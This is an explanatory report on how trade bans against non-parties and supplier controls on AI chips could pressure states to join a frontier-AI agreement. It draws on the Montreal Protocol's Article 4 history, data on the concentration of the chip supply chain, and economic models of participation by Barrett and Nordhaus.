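# Trade restrictions on non-parties and supplier controls as substitutes for universal participation in AI agreements

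## States outside an agreement and the two ways to reach them

A group of states can use trade restrictions on non-parties and supplier controls to put pressure on a state that has not joined their agreement. A treaty binds only the states that accept it. If the harm crosses borders, a country that stays out can keep causing it or take over the business that members have given up. Members of some treaties have responded by refusing to trade certain goods with outsiders. In other cases, the few states able to make a good have agreed on who may have it. Researchers have proposed similar measures for an agreement to limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which developers train on very large numbers of specialized chips.

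As of December 2026, no binding international limit on frontier AI is in force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the proposals for one as still conceptual or in early negotiation. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) had to assume a membership (the NATO states and China) to study how such an agreement might end. An AI holdout is therefore still hypothetical. The evidence on how one would behave comes from older treaties about other goods and from US controls on chip exports, which began in October 2022 and do not enforce a treaty.

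### What one absent state can do

A state that has accepted a treaty's obligations is a party to it, and any other state is a non-party. Most non-parties do a treaty little damage. A whaling ban, for example, is no less effective when a landlocked country doesn't sign it. A holdout is a non-party whose absence could defeat the treaty's purpose.

Finke describes how that could happen with AI. Suppose the parties cap the computation used to train any one model. A non-party that had been far behind then buys enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data center. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months. The fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data center, which would draw roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, allows twelve months. The parties might therefore have only months between the first sign of trouble and facing an equal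 competitor that is not bound by the cap. Finke recommends that they be able to leave on four months' notice so that they can stay ahead. Their departure could end the agreement even though the non-party had broken no promise.

Finke also suggests that such a case might count as a fundamental change of circumstances, which can justify withdrawal under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the treaty that sets the rules for other treaties. That looks doubtful, because the change must be one that the parties did not foresee, and negotiators who have read Finke will have foreseen it. The whole scenario also assumes that the parties can neither prevent nor predict the outsider's chip purchases, an assumption that chip controls are meant to make false.

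Even a state with no AI ambitions could undermine an agreement from outside by becoming a compute haven, a place where AI developers could train or run models free of the agreement's limits. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares this to a tax haven. Such a state would need land, electricity and lenient laws, and foreign developers could bring the rest. Belfield expects that states with their own AI rules would not tolerate a haven, and sees no reason for them to sell it chips that it would use to undercut their security and industries. Refusing to sell chips could stop a haven, because it depends on imported chips and foreign customers, but only delay a rival power, which may be able to build its own industry.

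Both dangers depend on computing power remaining the scarce input. Belfield grants that the case for controlling it weakens if larger training runs stop bringing worthwhile gains, if better algorithms make the same work possible with far fewer chips, or if developers learn to spread training across many sites.

### Two instruments

A non-party trade ban is a treaty rule that forbids parties to buy certain goods from non-parties or to sell such goods to them. For example, the towns around a lake might agree to limit their catch and to let their fish markets buy only from towns that signed. A town that stays out can fish as much as it likes, but it must use the catch itself or find buyers farther away. Each town that joins strengthens the rule by closing another market to outsiders. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, contains the best-known ban of this type, and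 the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts what its parties may sell to outsiders.

A supplier control is a restriction set by the states that make a scarce good, whether or not a treaty requires it. It works like a tool-hire shop that owns the only excavator in the district and lends it only to customers with a building permit. Because the shop owns the machine, it can set this condition without an agreement with its customers' neighbors, but only until somebody opens a second shop. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal body of states that export nuclear goods, works on this principle.

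Trade restrictions on non-parties and supplier controls overlap when a treaty's parties are the only makers of a good, because a ban on selling it to non-parties is then also a supplier control. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement combines the two. Its parties, including the states that make advanced AI chips, would promise not to export large quantities of the chips to any state without approved safeguards, which are inspections, records and security measures that show the recipient is using the chips as agreed.

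### Three effects that can come apart

Whether a restriction has worked depends on which of three effects its designers wanted. Inducement makes membership or compliance worth more than staying out, as when a town outside a fishing agreement accepts a catch limit to win back its customers. Denial leaves an outsider less able to do the forbidden thing, as when a customer without a permit cannot dig a hole. The third effect is preventing leakage, the movement of a restricted activity from parties to non-parties. Without the restriction, boat owners in the member towns might move their boats to the town outside and fish from there.

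A measure can achieve one of these aims without the others. If the town outside the agreement is content to eat its own fish, the ban neither induces it to join nor denies it anything it needs for fishing. The ban still prevents leakage, because boats from the other towns gain little by moving there.

Chip controls can be designed to deny chips to outsiders or to induce them to comply. The US controls, as Belfield described them in 2024, cut China off from advanced chips altogether, while a Secure Chips Agreement would let a state buy them once other states could verify its assurances. A permanent embargo can deny an outsider chips, but it gives the outsider no reason to comply, because the embargo would remain either way.

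Successful inducement ends denial, because the state that joins receives the goods. The commentary to a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), raises the case of a country that joins, builds a chip industry as a party and then withdraws. Its factories could keep producing chips for many years. Denial also has a drawback over time, because it encourages attempts to get around it. Belfield lists smuggling, training methods that need less computing power, and domestic chip industries, but judged in 2024 that the smuggling was fairly small and that self-sufficiency was years if not decades away.

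### How AI chips reach their users

Proposals for AI agreements concentrate on chips because computing power is, as Ansari puts it, excludable, meaning that a government can restrict access to the hardware. A government can also detect large installations by the power they draw and count the operations a chip performs. Algorithms and trained models are much harder to restrict once they are in circulation.

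An AI chip is a data-center processor for training and running large AI models. Production begins with design, where the American company Nvidia leads. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) also names AMD and Broadcom, which develops chips jointly with large data-center operators such as Google. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, also lists Amazon and the Chinese company Huawei among the main designers.

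Most designers leave the manufacturing to specialized plants, called fabs, which print the circuits onto silicon wafers with light. For the finest patterns, a fab needs an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit close beside it so that the two can exchange data very quickly. Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory into one unit. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that packaging affects the unit's speed, its power use, and how many of these expensive assemblies work, so it is no longer a low-technology last step. Contractors build the units into servers, which go into data centers. The owner of a data center may use the computing power itself or rent it out over a network as a cloud provider.

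Sources on market share count different things, so the figures below do not all describe AI chips alone. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiled 2025 figures for most steps. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) covers all contract chipmaking, including phone chips, so it understates the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's position in AI. The draft superintelligence treaty puts TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at around 90 percent. The memory shares come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Epoch AI estimates who owns AI computing power. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports Synergy Research Group's figures for all cloud infrastructure.

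| Step | Leading firms | Share | Period and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia (US) | about 86% of AI chips | 2025, Akimitsu |
| Design software | top three firms | 74% together | 2025, Akimitsu |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | 2025, Akimitsu |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), SMIC (China) | 72.5%, 5.9%, 5.4% | second quarter 2026, TrendForce |
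| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea), Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | 50%, 33%, 18% | second quarter 2026, Counterpoint Research |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | about 90% | 2025, Akimitsu |
| Ownership of AI computing power | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle (all US) | 71% together | fourth quarter 2025, Epoch AI |
| Cloud rental | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (all US), Alibaba (China) | 26%, 19%, 16%, 4% | third quarter 2026, Haranas |

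Akimitsu compares the steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a standard measure of market concentration that adds up the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly gets the maximum score of 10,000, and US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Lithography scores 10,000, packaging 8,100, high-bandwidth memory 4,174 and cloud services 1,410. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it, which is about 1.2 for packaging, 2.4 for memory and 7 for cloud services.

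For a supplier control, though, the nationality of the firms matters more than their number. Three American companies hold 61 percent of the cloud rental market, so one government can regulate all three, even though the market looks competitive by the index. In high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix's share fell from 64 to 50 percent in the year to mid-2026, while Samsung's rose from 15 to 33 percent. Both companies are Korean, and their combined share rose from 79 to 83 percent, so a control on this memory would need South Korea's cooperation as much as before. The physical sites are also few. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of fabs necessary for AI chip production at fewer than 20.

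Of the states that might stay outside an agreement, China has the most complete domestic supply chain. It has large capacity in older types of chip, assembly and cloud services, and a growing design and equipment industry, but it still faces constraints in several advanced steps. SMIC has nearly caught up with Samsung in contract chipmaking. TrendForce attributes SMIC's growth to consumer electronics and to supporting chips for AI servers, which are distinct from the AI processors themselves. The Chinese memory maker CXMT may be a more telling case, because its share of ordinary memory chips (DRAM) rose from 4 to 10 percent in a year and high-bandwidth memory consists of stacked DRAM. However, CXMT does not yet appear in Counterpoint Research's figures for high-bandwidth memory.

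Chip suppliers in turn depend on China, which produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips. Akimitsu shows that even a steep rise in gallium's price would barely change the price of a chip, because gallium is such a small part of the cost. The danger for buyers is losing the supply altogether.

Belfield and Ansari disagree about how long the concentration will last. In 2024, Belfield thought it was unlikely to change for the foreseeable future because it had taken decades and trillions of dollars to build. Ansari, writing in 2026, thinks the window is already narrowing. Lithography and packaging support Belfield's view for now, since one firm still holds all or nearly all of each market, but the memory figures give some support to Ansari's.

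Companies can also use chips they do not own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* found that as of early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, rented most of the computing power they used. American cloud companies commonly build data centers abroad, and Chinese companies can rent capacity outside China. Companies in a state that cannot import AI chips may therefore still use chips located elsewhere. Remote access, the use of AI chips over a network by a customer who does not hold them, needs a separate rule.

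### Four questions for every case

Ozone-depleting gases, weapons chemicals, reactor fuel and processors are very different goods, but the attempts to control them can be compared by asking the same questions about each: who had to cooperate, what a state outside the agreement lost, whether it could make the good or buy it elsewhere, and what it could do to regain supply.

The number of states that must cooperate depends on the instrument. A ban on buying from non-parties needs most of the states that buy from the outsider to take part. A supplier control needs only the states that make the restricted good, but nearly all of them must take part, because a single holdout can sell the outsider what the others withhold. Belfield counts five such states for AI chips: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

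A state outside an agreement may lose access to an export market, an ingredient or a machine, and the loss may take time to hurt. Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile because each generation soon falls behind the next, and a developer without new ones cannot compete at the frontier. That holds in an open race, but under an agreement with a fixed cap on computation, an outsider would only need enough chips to reach the cap, and old ones would count toward it. Epoch AI notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

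Other sources of supply include domestic industry, sellers outside the arrangement, smugglers and, for computing power, rented access to someone else's data center. The available sources can change while the agreement is in force, so a control that works in its first year may not work in its tenth.

To regain supply, the outsider might have to join the treaty or accept a condition of supply, a term the recipient must agree to before it may receive controlled goods. Under Belfield's plan, the participating states could reconsider their refusal to supply a country once it came into compliance. An outsider that has no such route, or doubts that the suppliers would honor it, has good reason to spend its money on a source of its own.

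## The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties

Every member state of the United Nations now belongs to the Montreal Protocol. Governments agreed on it in September 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap chemicals that cooled refrigerators, propelled sprays and cleaned circuit boards, and halons, which put out fires. Both rise into the upper atmosphere and break down ozone, the gas that absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes, so a few large countries outside the treaty could have undone the parties' cuts.

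The Protocol limits how much of the chemicals each party may produce and consume. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Developed countries first agreed to halve their CFCs by 1998, and later to end them almost completely by the end of 1995. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person had ten more years.

### Article 4, step by step

The treaty's rules on trade with non-parties are in *Article 4*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which hosts the treaty's secretariat. The first rule required each party to ban imports from non-parties of the CFCs and halons the treaty originally controlled. It took effect on 1 January 1990, a year after the treaty came into force, and meant that CFC producers in non-party states could no longer sell to member countries.

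A ban on exports to non-parties followed on 1 January 1993. The original treaty had a weaker rule, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). It banned such exports only from developing countries, which made few of the chemicals. Developed countries could still export to non-parties, but from 1993 they could no longer subtract those exports when they calculated their consumption. Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes, imports 10 and exports 30, so that its consumption is 80 tonnes. If 20 of the exported tonnes go to a non-party and no longer count as exports, its consumption rises to 100, and it may have to cut sales at home to stay under its limit. This gives it a reason to persuade the importing country to join. Amendments in the early 1990s replaced this rule with an outright export ban for all parties.

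The parties next turned to products that contain the chemicals and listed six kinds: vehicle air conditioners, refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment, aerosols other than medical ones, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and pre-polymers, which are ingredients for foam. The list took effect in May 1992, and parties that had not objected to it had a year to ban imports of these products from non-parties. As the treaty grew to cover more chemicals, the parties did not draw up further lists. They expected to phase out the chemicals themselves before any such ban could start, and by then the main producers had joined.

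The rules on technology are looser. Each party undertakes "to the fullest practicable extent to discourage" exports to non-parties of technology for making or using the chemicals. It must also not give new subsidies, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports that would help a non-party produce the chemicals. Equipment for recycling or destroying them, or for developing alternatives, is exempt. These looser rules could have been a weakness, because a country that can no longer buy CFCs has a reason to build its own plant, and the export ban did not cover the machinery.

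Paragraph 8 of Article 4 lets a meeting of the parties exempt a non-party from the trade ban if it finds that the state fully complies with the treaty's schedule for cutting the chemicals and with Article 4 itself, which bars trade in them with other non-parties. The state must also have submitted data to prove this. States did apply, and Victor (1996) reports in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* that the treaty's Implementation Committee, a small group of parties that handles compliance problems, examined data from non-parties to decide which of them deserved the exemption. The penalty thus depends on what a state does rather than on whether it has signed, a distinction that also matters in trade law.

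### Goods that carry no trace

Article 4 also required the parties to decide by 1994 whether they could ban imports of goods that non-parties had made with the chemicals but that did not contain them. This was a much larger class of goods, which in the late 1980s ranged from electronics to flash-frozen food. A finished radio, for instance, contains none of the CFC solvent used to clean its circuit board.

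The treaty's expert panel on technology and economics studied the question in 1993. According to the OECD, the panel found that laboratories could detect traces of CFCs in some goods, though at great expense, but not in others, including electronics. Inspectors would have had to test a huge range of products to catch very small amounts. The panel judged that the costs greatly outweighed the benefit to the ozone layer, and the parties dropped the idea at their meeting in Bangkok that year (decision V/17 in UNEP's list of decisions, *Restrictions on trade with non-parties*). They asked the panel to revisit the question regularly, so in theory they could still adopt such a ban.

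The parties later had the same difficulty with methyl bromide, a pesticide. Customs officers cannot tell whether a grower fumigated a crop with it, so the parties banned trade in the chemical and its cans with non-parties, but not trade in fumigated crops.

An AI agreement would face a harder version of this problem. A customs officer can find a chip in a crate, but software or a drug design may not show which model helped produce it or where a developer trained that model. A ban on trading chips with outsiders resembles the Montreal Protocol's ban on trading CFCs, but a ban on what outsiders make with their chips resembles the one that the Protocol's parties gave up.

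### Thailand and South Korea

What a country would lose by staying out of the protocol depended on whether it made the chemicals itself and on what it exported. Thailand, which made none, joined as early as 1989. Jha and Hoffmann give two main reasons for this in *Achieving Objectives of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, a collection of case studies from the United Nations trade and development body UNCTAD. Thailand would otherwise have lost its main foreign suppliers of CFCs, and its exports, especially electronics, were likely to depend increasingly on industries that used CFCs.

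South Korea was less vulnerable to a loss of supply. According to the OECD, its domestic production of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from 36 percent of consumption in 1989 to 52 percent in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. The first estimates of the cost of switching to substitutes were also much higher than the aid the treaty was likely to provide. But South Korea's electronics exports, worth $13.5 billion in 1989, depended on access to the American and European markets. It joined in 1992, and the OECD considers it perhaps the most important example of a country that joined because of the trade rules.

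But $13.5 billion overstates the danger. The Korean study in Jha and Hoffmann's collection estimates that the Protocol affected 42.4 percent of electronics exports. If the share was the same in 1989, about $5.7 billion of exports were affected. Some of these exports were cleaned with CFCs but did not contain them, and in 1993, the year after South Korea joined, the parties gave up the idea of banning such goods. Korean makers of refrigerators and air conditioners faced an actual ban, while the ban on circuit boards was only a possibility, though in 1992 their makers could not know how the expert panel would decide.

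The OECD lists six other reasons why South Korea, like other countries, might have joined:

- a common interest in the ozone layer, at a time of high public concern
- the prospect of financial help
- technical cooperation on substitutes
- the ten-year grace period for developing countries
- pressure from exporters of the chemicals, who had a reason to bring their customers into the treaty
- clear signals from multinational companies that they were abandoning the chemicals

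Financial aid and extra time to comply do not explain South Korea's decision to join well. In 1992 the country used 0.62 kilograms of controlled substances per person, about twice the limit for treatment as a developing country. It therefore had no grace period and had to pay into the treaty's aid fund. This lasted until 1994, when the parties reinstated it as a developing country after its use had fallen to 0.29 kilograms. Even then, it accepted a resolution that asked reinstated countries not to draw on the fund.

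Jha and Hoffmann take South Korea's late accession as a sign that trade mattered less than people sometimes claim. Korean companies worried about the cost, and because the country made most of its own CFCs, it could afford to wait. But the date can also support the opposite conclusion. The import and export bans on the chemicals themselves threatened South Korea a good deal less than the ban on refrigerators and air conditioners, which parties had to apply within a year of May 1992. South Korea passed a law to control the chemicals in April 1991 and joined the treaty the next year, about when staying out would have started to hurt it.

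Membership was expensive for Korea. One leading Korean refrigerator maker spent more than $130 million over three years on a plant for CFC-free models. Korean companies also complained that foreign patent holders demanded very high royalties for substitutes. From 1990, the government paid a state research institute to develop domestic substitutes.

### Taiwan, which could not join

Taiwan had much the same industries as South Korea and exported $12.5 billion of electronics in 1989. China's claim to the island kept it out of the treaty, but it complied anyway. The government began to regulate the chemicals in 1989, and in 1990 the head of Taiwan's environmental agency argued that the island had to comply voluntarily to protect its trade. Taiwan's CFC consumption fell by about a third between 1986 and 1990, while South Korea's more than doubled. By 1996 Taiwan used no new CFCs.

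Taiwan may be better evidence than South Korea for the power of the trade threat. It could not receive money from the treaty's fund, claim a grace period or vote at meetings, which rules out several rival explanations. Other explanations remain, since Taiwanese companies had the same foreign customers as Korean ones and heard the same announcements that CFCs had no future.

Some parties did not think the ban applied to Taiwan, because Article 4 refers to trade with "any State not party" and most governments did not recognize Taiwan as a state. The parties failed to settle this point at their meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992, and British officials spent much of early 1993 on it. The Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), a letter to a British diplomat in Brussels, shows that Britain had told Hong Kong, then its colony, that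 the Protocol allowed the colony to trade CFCs with Taiwan. The US State Department favored the same interpretation. The European Commission took the opposite view, because the European regulation referred to "non-parties" without using the word "State".

Britain had commercial reasons for its position. Hong Kong traded CFCs with Taiwan, and British companies owned plants there. The government's own lawyer gave the interpretation only lukewarm support. In an internal memo, *Montreal Protocol*, Barrett (1993) called it legitimate but rather literal, and not fully in line with the treaty's environmental aims. She also warned that if Taiwan did count as a non-party, as the Commission held, and the parties could not agree on what to do about it, they might be unable to lift the ban. Paragraph 8 exempts a non-party only if a meeting of the parties finds that the "State" complies, and China opposed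 anything that might treat Taiwan as a state, so Taiwan could have met every target without earning the exemption.

The parties could have outvoted China with a two-thirds majority. In another internal memo, *Montreal Protocol*, Hogwood (1993) thought this unlikely because China's membership was "the jewel in the crown" and nobody wanted to risk losing it. Britain could also act outside the treaty. Ian Fletcher, an official at the trade department, advised that governments could restrict trade with Taiwan on their own if its CFC policy was inadequate, although the Protocol did not require them to.

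So Taiwan changed its industry under threat of a trade ban that at least two major parties had privately concluded did not legally apply. Taiwan could not rely on that conclusion, because the Commission disagreed and Britain was still trying to change the wording of the European regulation in June 1993, as the Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol* (1993) shows.

### India, China and the Multilateral Fund

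The trade rules did not bring in most developing countries by themselves. The OECD found that, apart from Mexico, very few of them joined before the parties met in London in June 1990, although the import ban had already started and the treaty offered them ten extra years to comply. India and China mattered most. They used few CFCs per person, but they had nearly 40 percent of the world's population, and millions of their citizens would soon be able to afford refrigerators.

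Both countries had large home markets and could make the chemicals themselves. India produced most of what it used. Jha and Hoffmann's study of India found only two industries with a strong link to foreign trade in the chemicals: companies that imported one type of halon for fire-fighting equipment, and the new CFC producers, who had planned to sell about three quarters of their output abroad. These interests may have strengthened the case for joining, but Jha and Hoffmann put much more weight on money and technology.

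Zhao and Ortolano's *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, which draws on interviews with officials, reports that China's ministries disagreed about joining the protocol. The State Planning Commission feared that the treaty would slow economic growth, and the chemical ministry feared for its newly built factories. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised refrigerator makers, wanted to join because they could not otherwise export CFC refrigerators to the treaty's parties. The trade rules were not enough to settle the dispute, and the ministries eventually agreed that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical help.

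China and India then negotiated together for a fund, and they had a strong bargaining position because their CFC use could grow so quickly. They argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should bear most of the cost of repairing it. The London meeting created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of giving up the chemicals. China joined in June 1991 and India in 1992.

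Developed countries set the fund at $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and added $80 million for the accession of India and China. They agreed on a further $510 million for 1994 to 1996 and $540 million for 1997 to 1999, for a total of $1.29 billion over nine years. This was far less than the recipients thought they needed. India estimated its costs at nearly $2 billion, a figure the fund never accepted. By July 1998, the fund had approved about $49 million for Indian projects.

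Payment also had a drawback. The OECD noted that some countries quickly acquired new capacity to make the chemicals so they could claim more compensation for closing it. A fund that paid states to give up chip factories or data centers could create the same incentive.

The OECD considers it impossible to separate how much of the result was due to money and how much to trade. Asking the governments would not settle it either, since countries rarely admit that economic pressure made them join, according to the Indian study in Jha and Hoffmann's collection. The OECD does suggest that the fund brought in India and China, and that the market outside the treaty was then so small that almost every other country was better off inside. Each new member made that market smaller still, a tipping effect that economists have since modeled. By 1997 the treaty had 163 parties. The 24 countries outside had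 about 120 million people in total and no significant producer of the chemicals.

This account is plausible and fits the dates. Thailand, which depended on imports, joined within two years of the signing, while India and China, which could supply themselves, held out until they were offered funding. The account also implies that the trade ban was weakest against the states that could do the most damage from outside the protocol.

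Markets were also moving away from CFCs. China's refrigerator exports fell by 58 percent between 1988 and 1991, before the ban on listed products took effect, while the Chinese companies that had switched to CFC-free models sold more abroad. Substitutes were cheaper and arrived sooner than almost anyone had expected in 1987. A trade ban is more likely to work when what outsiders must give up is already losing value. Computing power has been gaining value, so the designers of an AI agreement could not count on this advantage.

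### Recruitment or migration

The people who negotiated Article 4 later disagreed about its main purpose. Some thought it was to get as many countries as possible to join. Others thought it was to stop CFC factories from moving to countries outside the treaty, and saw new members as a side effect.

The text gives some support to each side. Paragraph 8 fits the concern about migration, because parties that cared only about recruitment would have had little reason to exempt a state that complied without joining. The export ban fits recruitment better, because cutting off an outsider's supplies makes staying out harder but does not stop factories from moving there, and may even attract them.

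If the aim was to stop companies from moving production to escape the treaty, the record looks very good. The OECD knew of very few that had done so. It gives the trade rules only part of the credit, because a company gains nothing by moving when almost every country is a party, and the fund had helped bring countries in. The falling cost of substitutes must also have made moving less attractive, since a new CFC factory would have been a poor investment anywhere in the 1990s.

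### Leakage among the parties

The treaty gave developing countries a grace period before they had to cut consumption. Between 1986 and 1994, China's consumption of CFCs and halons rose by 95 percent and India's by 193 percent, all of which the treaty allowed. These later deadlines also created a black market. Owners of old air conditioners in rich countries still wanted CFCs after the phase-out there, and factories elsewhere still made them. Smugglers moved an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year in the mid-1990s, often by labeling new CFCs as recycled ones.

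Article 4 could not stop this because most of the sellers were in countries that had joined. In 1997 the parties responded by making import and export licenses compulsory. They also agreed that a country still making a chemical after its deadline could not export used or recycled supplies of it. But they rejected a proposal to ban trade with parties that failed to set up a licensing system, although they used the same penalty against non-parties. Similar problems have continued. In 2018 scientists noticed an unexplained rise in emissions of one CFC, and investigators later discovered illegal production in China, which had been a party for more than 25 years.

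### New amendments, new outsiders

The Protocol reached universal membership in 2009, so the original trade ban no longer applied to any state. However, each amendment that adds chemicals creates new non-parties, because paragraph 9 of Article 4 treats a state as a non-party for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted. In 1997, when the Protocol had 163 parties, only 72 had ratified the 1992 Copenhagen Amendment.

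The definition of a non-party caused problems for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), CFC substitutes that do less harm to the ozone layer. Article 4 banned trade in HCFCs with non-parties from 2004, but two amendments dealt with these chemicals. In comments that UNEP circulated in 2003, Argentina asked the parties to settle whether a state that had not ratified the later amendment counted as a non-party. South Korea was among the parties that broke the ban, exporting 37 tonnes of HCFCs in 2008 and 18.2 tonnes in 2009 to a state that was not party to the Copenhagen amendment. In UNEP's *Decision XXII/16*, the parties found South Korea in breach but took no further action because it had promised to stop.

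The latest amendment, which the parties adopted in Kigali in October 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These replaced CFCs and HCFCs in many uses and do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment came into force in 2019 and extends the import and export bans to HFCs from 1 January 2033. This gives non-parties more than sixteen years between the amendment's adoption and the bans, compared with little more than two years between the signing of the original Protocol and its first import ban.

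The Taipei Times (2023) reported that more than 150 countries had joined the Kigali Amendment by November 2023, which left fewer than 50 of the Protocol's 198 parties outside it. None of those outside has lost any trade under the HFC ban yet, so the ratifications so far are, at most, a response to the prospect of losing trade. Some governments already distinguish in law between parties and non-parties to the amendment. For example, the New Zealand Government's *Ozone Layer Protection Amendment Regulations 2018* (2018) define a party, for HFCs, as a party to the Kigali Amendment.

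Taiwan still cannot join and is again following the rules as a non-party. It bans certain imports under a domestic regulation named after the Montreal Protocol, according to a notice to the World Trade Organization, *Chinese Taipei #5967 (v.1)* (2020). In 2023 it proposed requiring companies to apply before importing limited amounts of HFCs. In February 2025 it issued two sets of HFC rules in response to the Kigali Amendment, according to Taiwan Today's *MOENV announces new regulations on HFCs* (2025), almost eight years before the trade ban is due to begin.

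## When a threat to cut trade brings states in: models and treaty data

In 1997 the economist Scott Barrett built a formal model of the tipping effect behind the Montreal Protocol. Each country in the model would rather let the others pay to protect the environment, so a treaty without penalties attracts few members. Barrett added a ban on trade between members and outsiders, and a minimum participation clause, under which the treaty takes effect only when a set number of states have joined. If outsiders believe that members will carry out the ban, the two provisions together can bring every state in, so that members never have to cut trade.

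### An example with 100 states

The numbers in this simplified example are invented. Suppose there are 100 equal states, and joining costs each one 30 after subtracting what it gains from its own cuts. Each state gains 1 from every other state it trades with, but members can trade only with members and outsiders only with outsiders. The table leaves out the benefit a state gets from other states' cuts, because it gets that benefit whether or not it joins.

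| Other states inside | Value of joining | Value of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 | 99 |
| 50 | 20 | 49 |
| 64 | 34 | 35 |
| 65 | 35 | 34 |
| 99 | 69 | 0 |

A state gains from joining once 65 others have joined. It can then trade with 65 states instead of 34, and the difference of 31 is more than the cost of 30.

Participation is stable when either no state or every state has joined, because the first state to change its position would lose all its trade. The minimum participation clause moves states from no participation to full participation. If the treaty takes effect only with its 66th member, states can sign early without paying anything or losing any trade. Once 66 have signed, every state still outside does better by joining.

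A trade ban could bring states into a treaty that leaves them all worse off. With every state inside, each has 69 before counting what it gains from the others' cuts, compared with 99 without a treaty, so they are better off only if each gains more than 30 from those cuts.

Now suppose that one state is nearly self-sufficient and values trade with each of the 99 others at only 0.2. Even if all of them have joined, it would gain only 19.8 in trade by joining, which is less than 30, so it stays out unless the others pay it more than 10.2. South Korea, which depended on exports to members, was closer to the ordinary states in this example, while India and China were closer to the self-sufficient one and held out for money. China's growing ability to make its own chips could put it in the same position under an AI agreement.

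The ban can also fail because joining costs too much. If joining cost more than 99, even an ordinary state would stay out and lose all its trade. A government that believes its security depends on frontier AI might put the cost that high.

A supplier control has no tipping point of this kind, because an outsider's loss depends on whether the few producers act together, not on how many other states have joined. The outsider only has to decide whether the good is worth more to it than what it would give up by joining.

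### Whether members would carry out the threat

Members also lose trade when they cut off outsiders. When the treaty in the example takes effect with 66 members, each member loses trade worth 34. When only one state remains outside, each member loses 1 and the outsider loses 99. Members therefore lose the most from carrying out the threat at the start, when the treaty most needs new members.

Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, argues that the Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade was credible because its members feared leakage, so restricting trade would also protect them. Barrett adds that the members never needed to impose the restrictions. This oversimplifies, because the import ban began when most developing countries were still outside the treaty.

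Even in theory, a trade embargo does not always help. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) models two groups of countries that differ in their demand for fuel and in the damage they suffer from climate change. Members of a climate treaty can threaten to stop trading with countries that stay out. Depending on the model's parameters, the embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. In other cases it would have held a global agreement together, but the threat was not credible.

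Payments between members could make the threat credible in some of those cases. A country that would lose heavily from an embargo may support it if other members cover part of its losses. The Multilateral Fund, by contrast, paid countries to comply. An AI agreement might need both kinds of payment, one for states that give up AI development and one for chip-making states that give up sales.

### Climate clubs

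William Nordhaus, another economist, proposed using trade penalties against climate change in his 2015 presidential address to the American Economic Association. Members of his "climate club" would adopt a common carbon price and charge a tariff on imports from every country that did not. He simulated the choices of 15 regions, with tariffs from 0 to 10 percent and target carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide. At the lower prices, a tariff of a few percent brought in every region. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff left participation well short of full, because a higher carbon price makes membership more expensive without raising the penalty for staying out. By the same logic, an AI agreement with stricter limits would need stronger penalties.

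Nordhaus assumed that all countries would agree beforehand not to retaliate against the club's tariffs. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, doubt that anyone would keep such a promise, because a country refrains from imposing tariffs only if it expects others to retaliate. In their model, joining can be a country's best choice whatever the others do, but only if there is no retaliation. With retaliation, joining is either never worthwhile or worthwhile only once membership passes a tipping point.

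The 100-state example has the same structure as the case with retaliation, because trade stops in both directions. A state gains by joining if the other states inside outnumber those outside by more than 30. Even if joining cost almost nothing, a state would want at least half of the others to join first. A government with no idea what the others will do is safer staying out, although all of them might be better off if they all joined.

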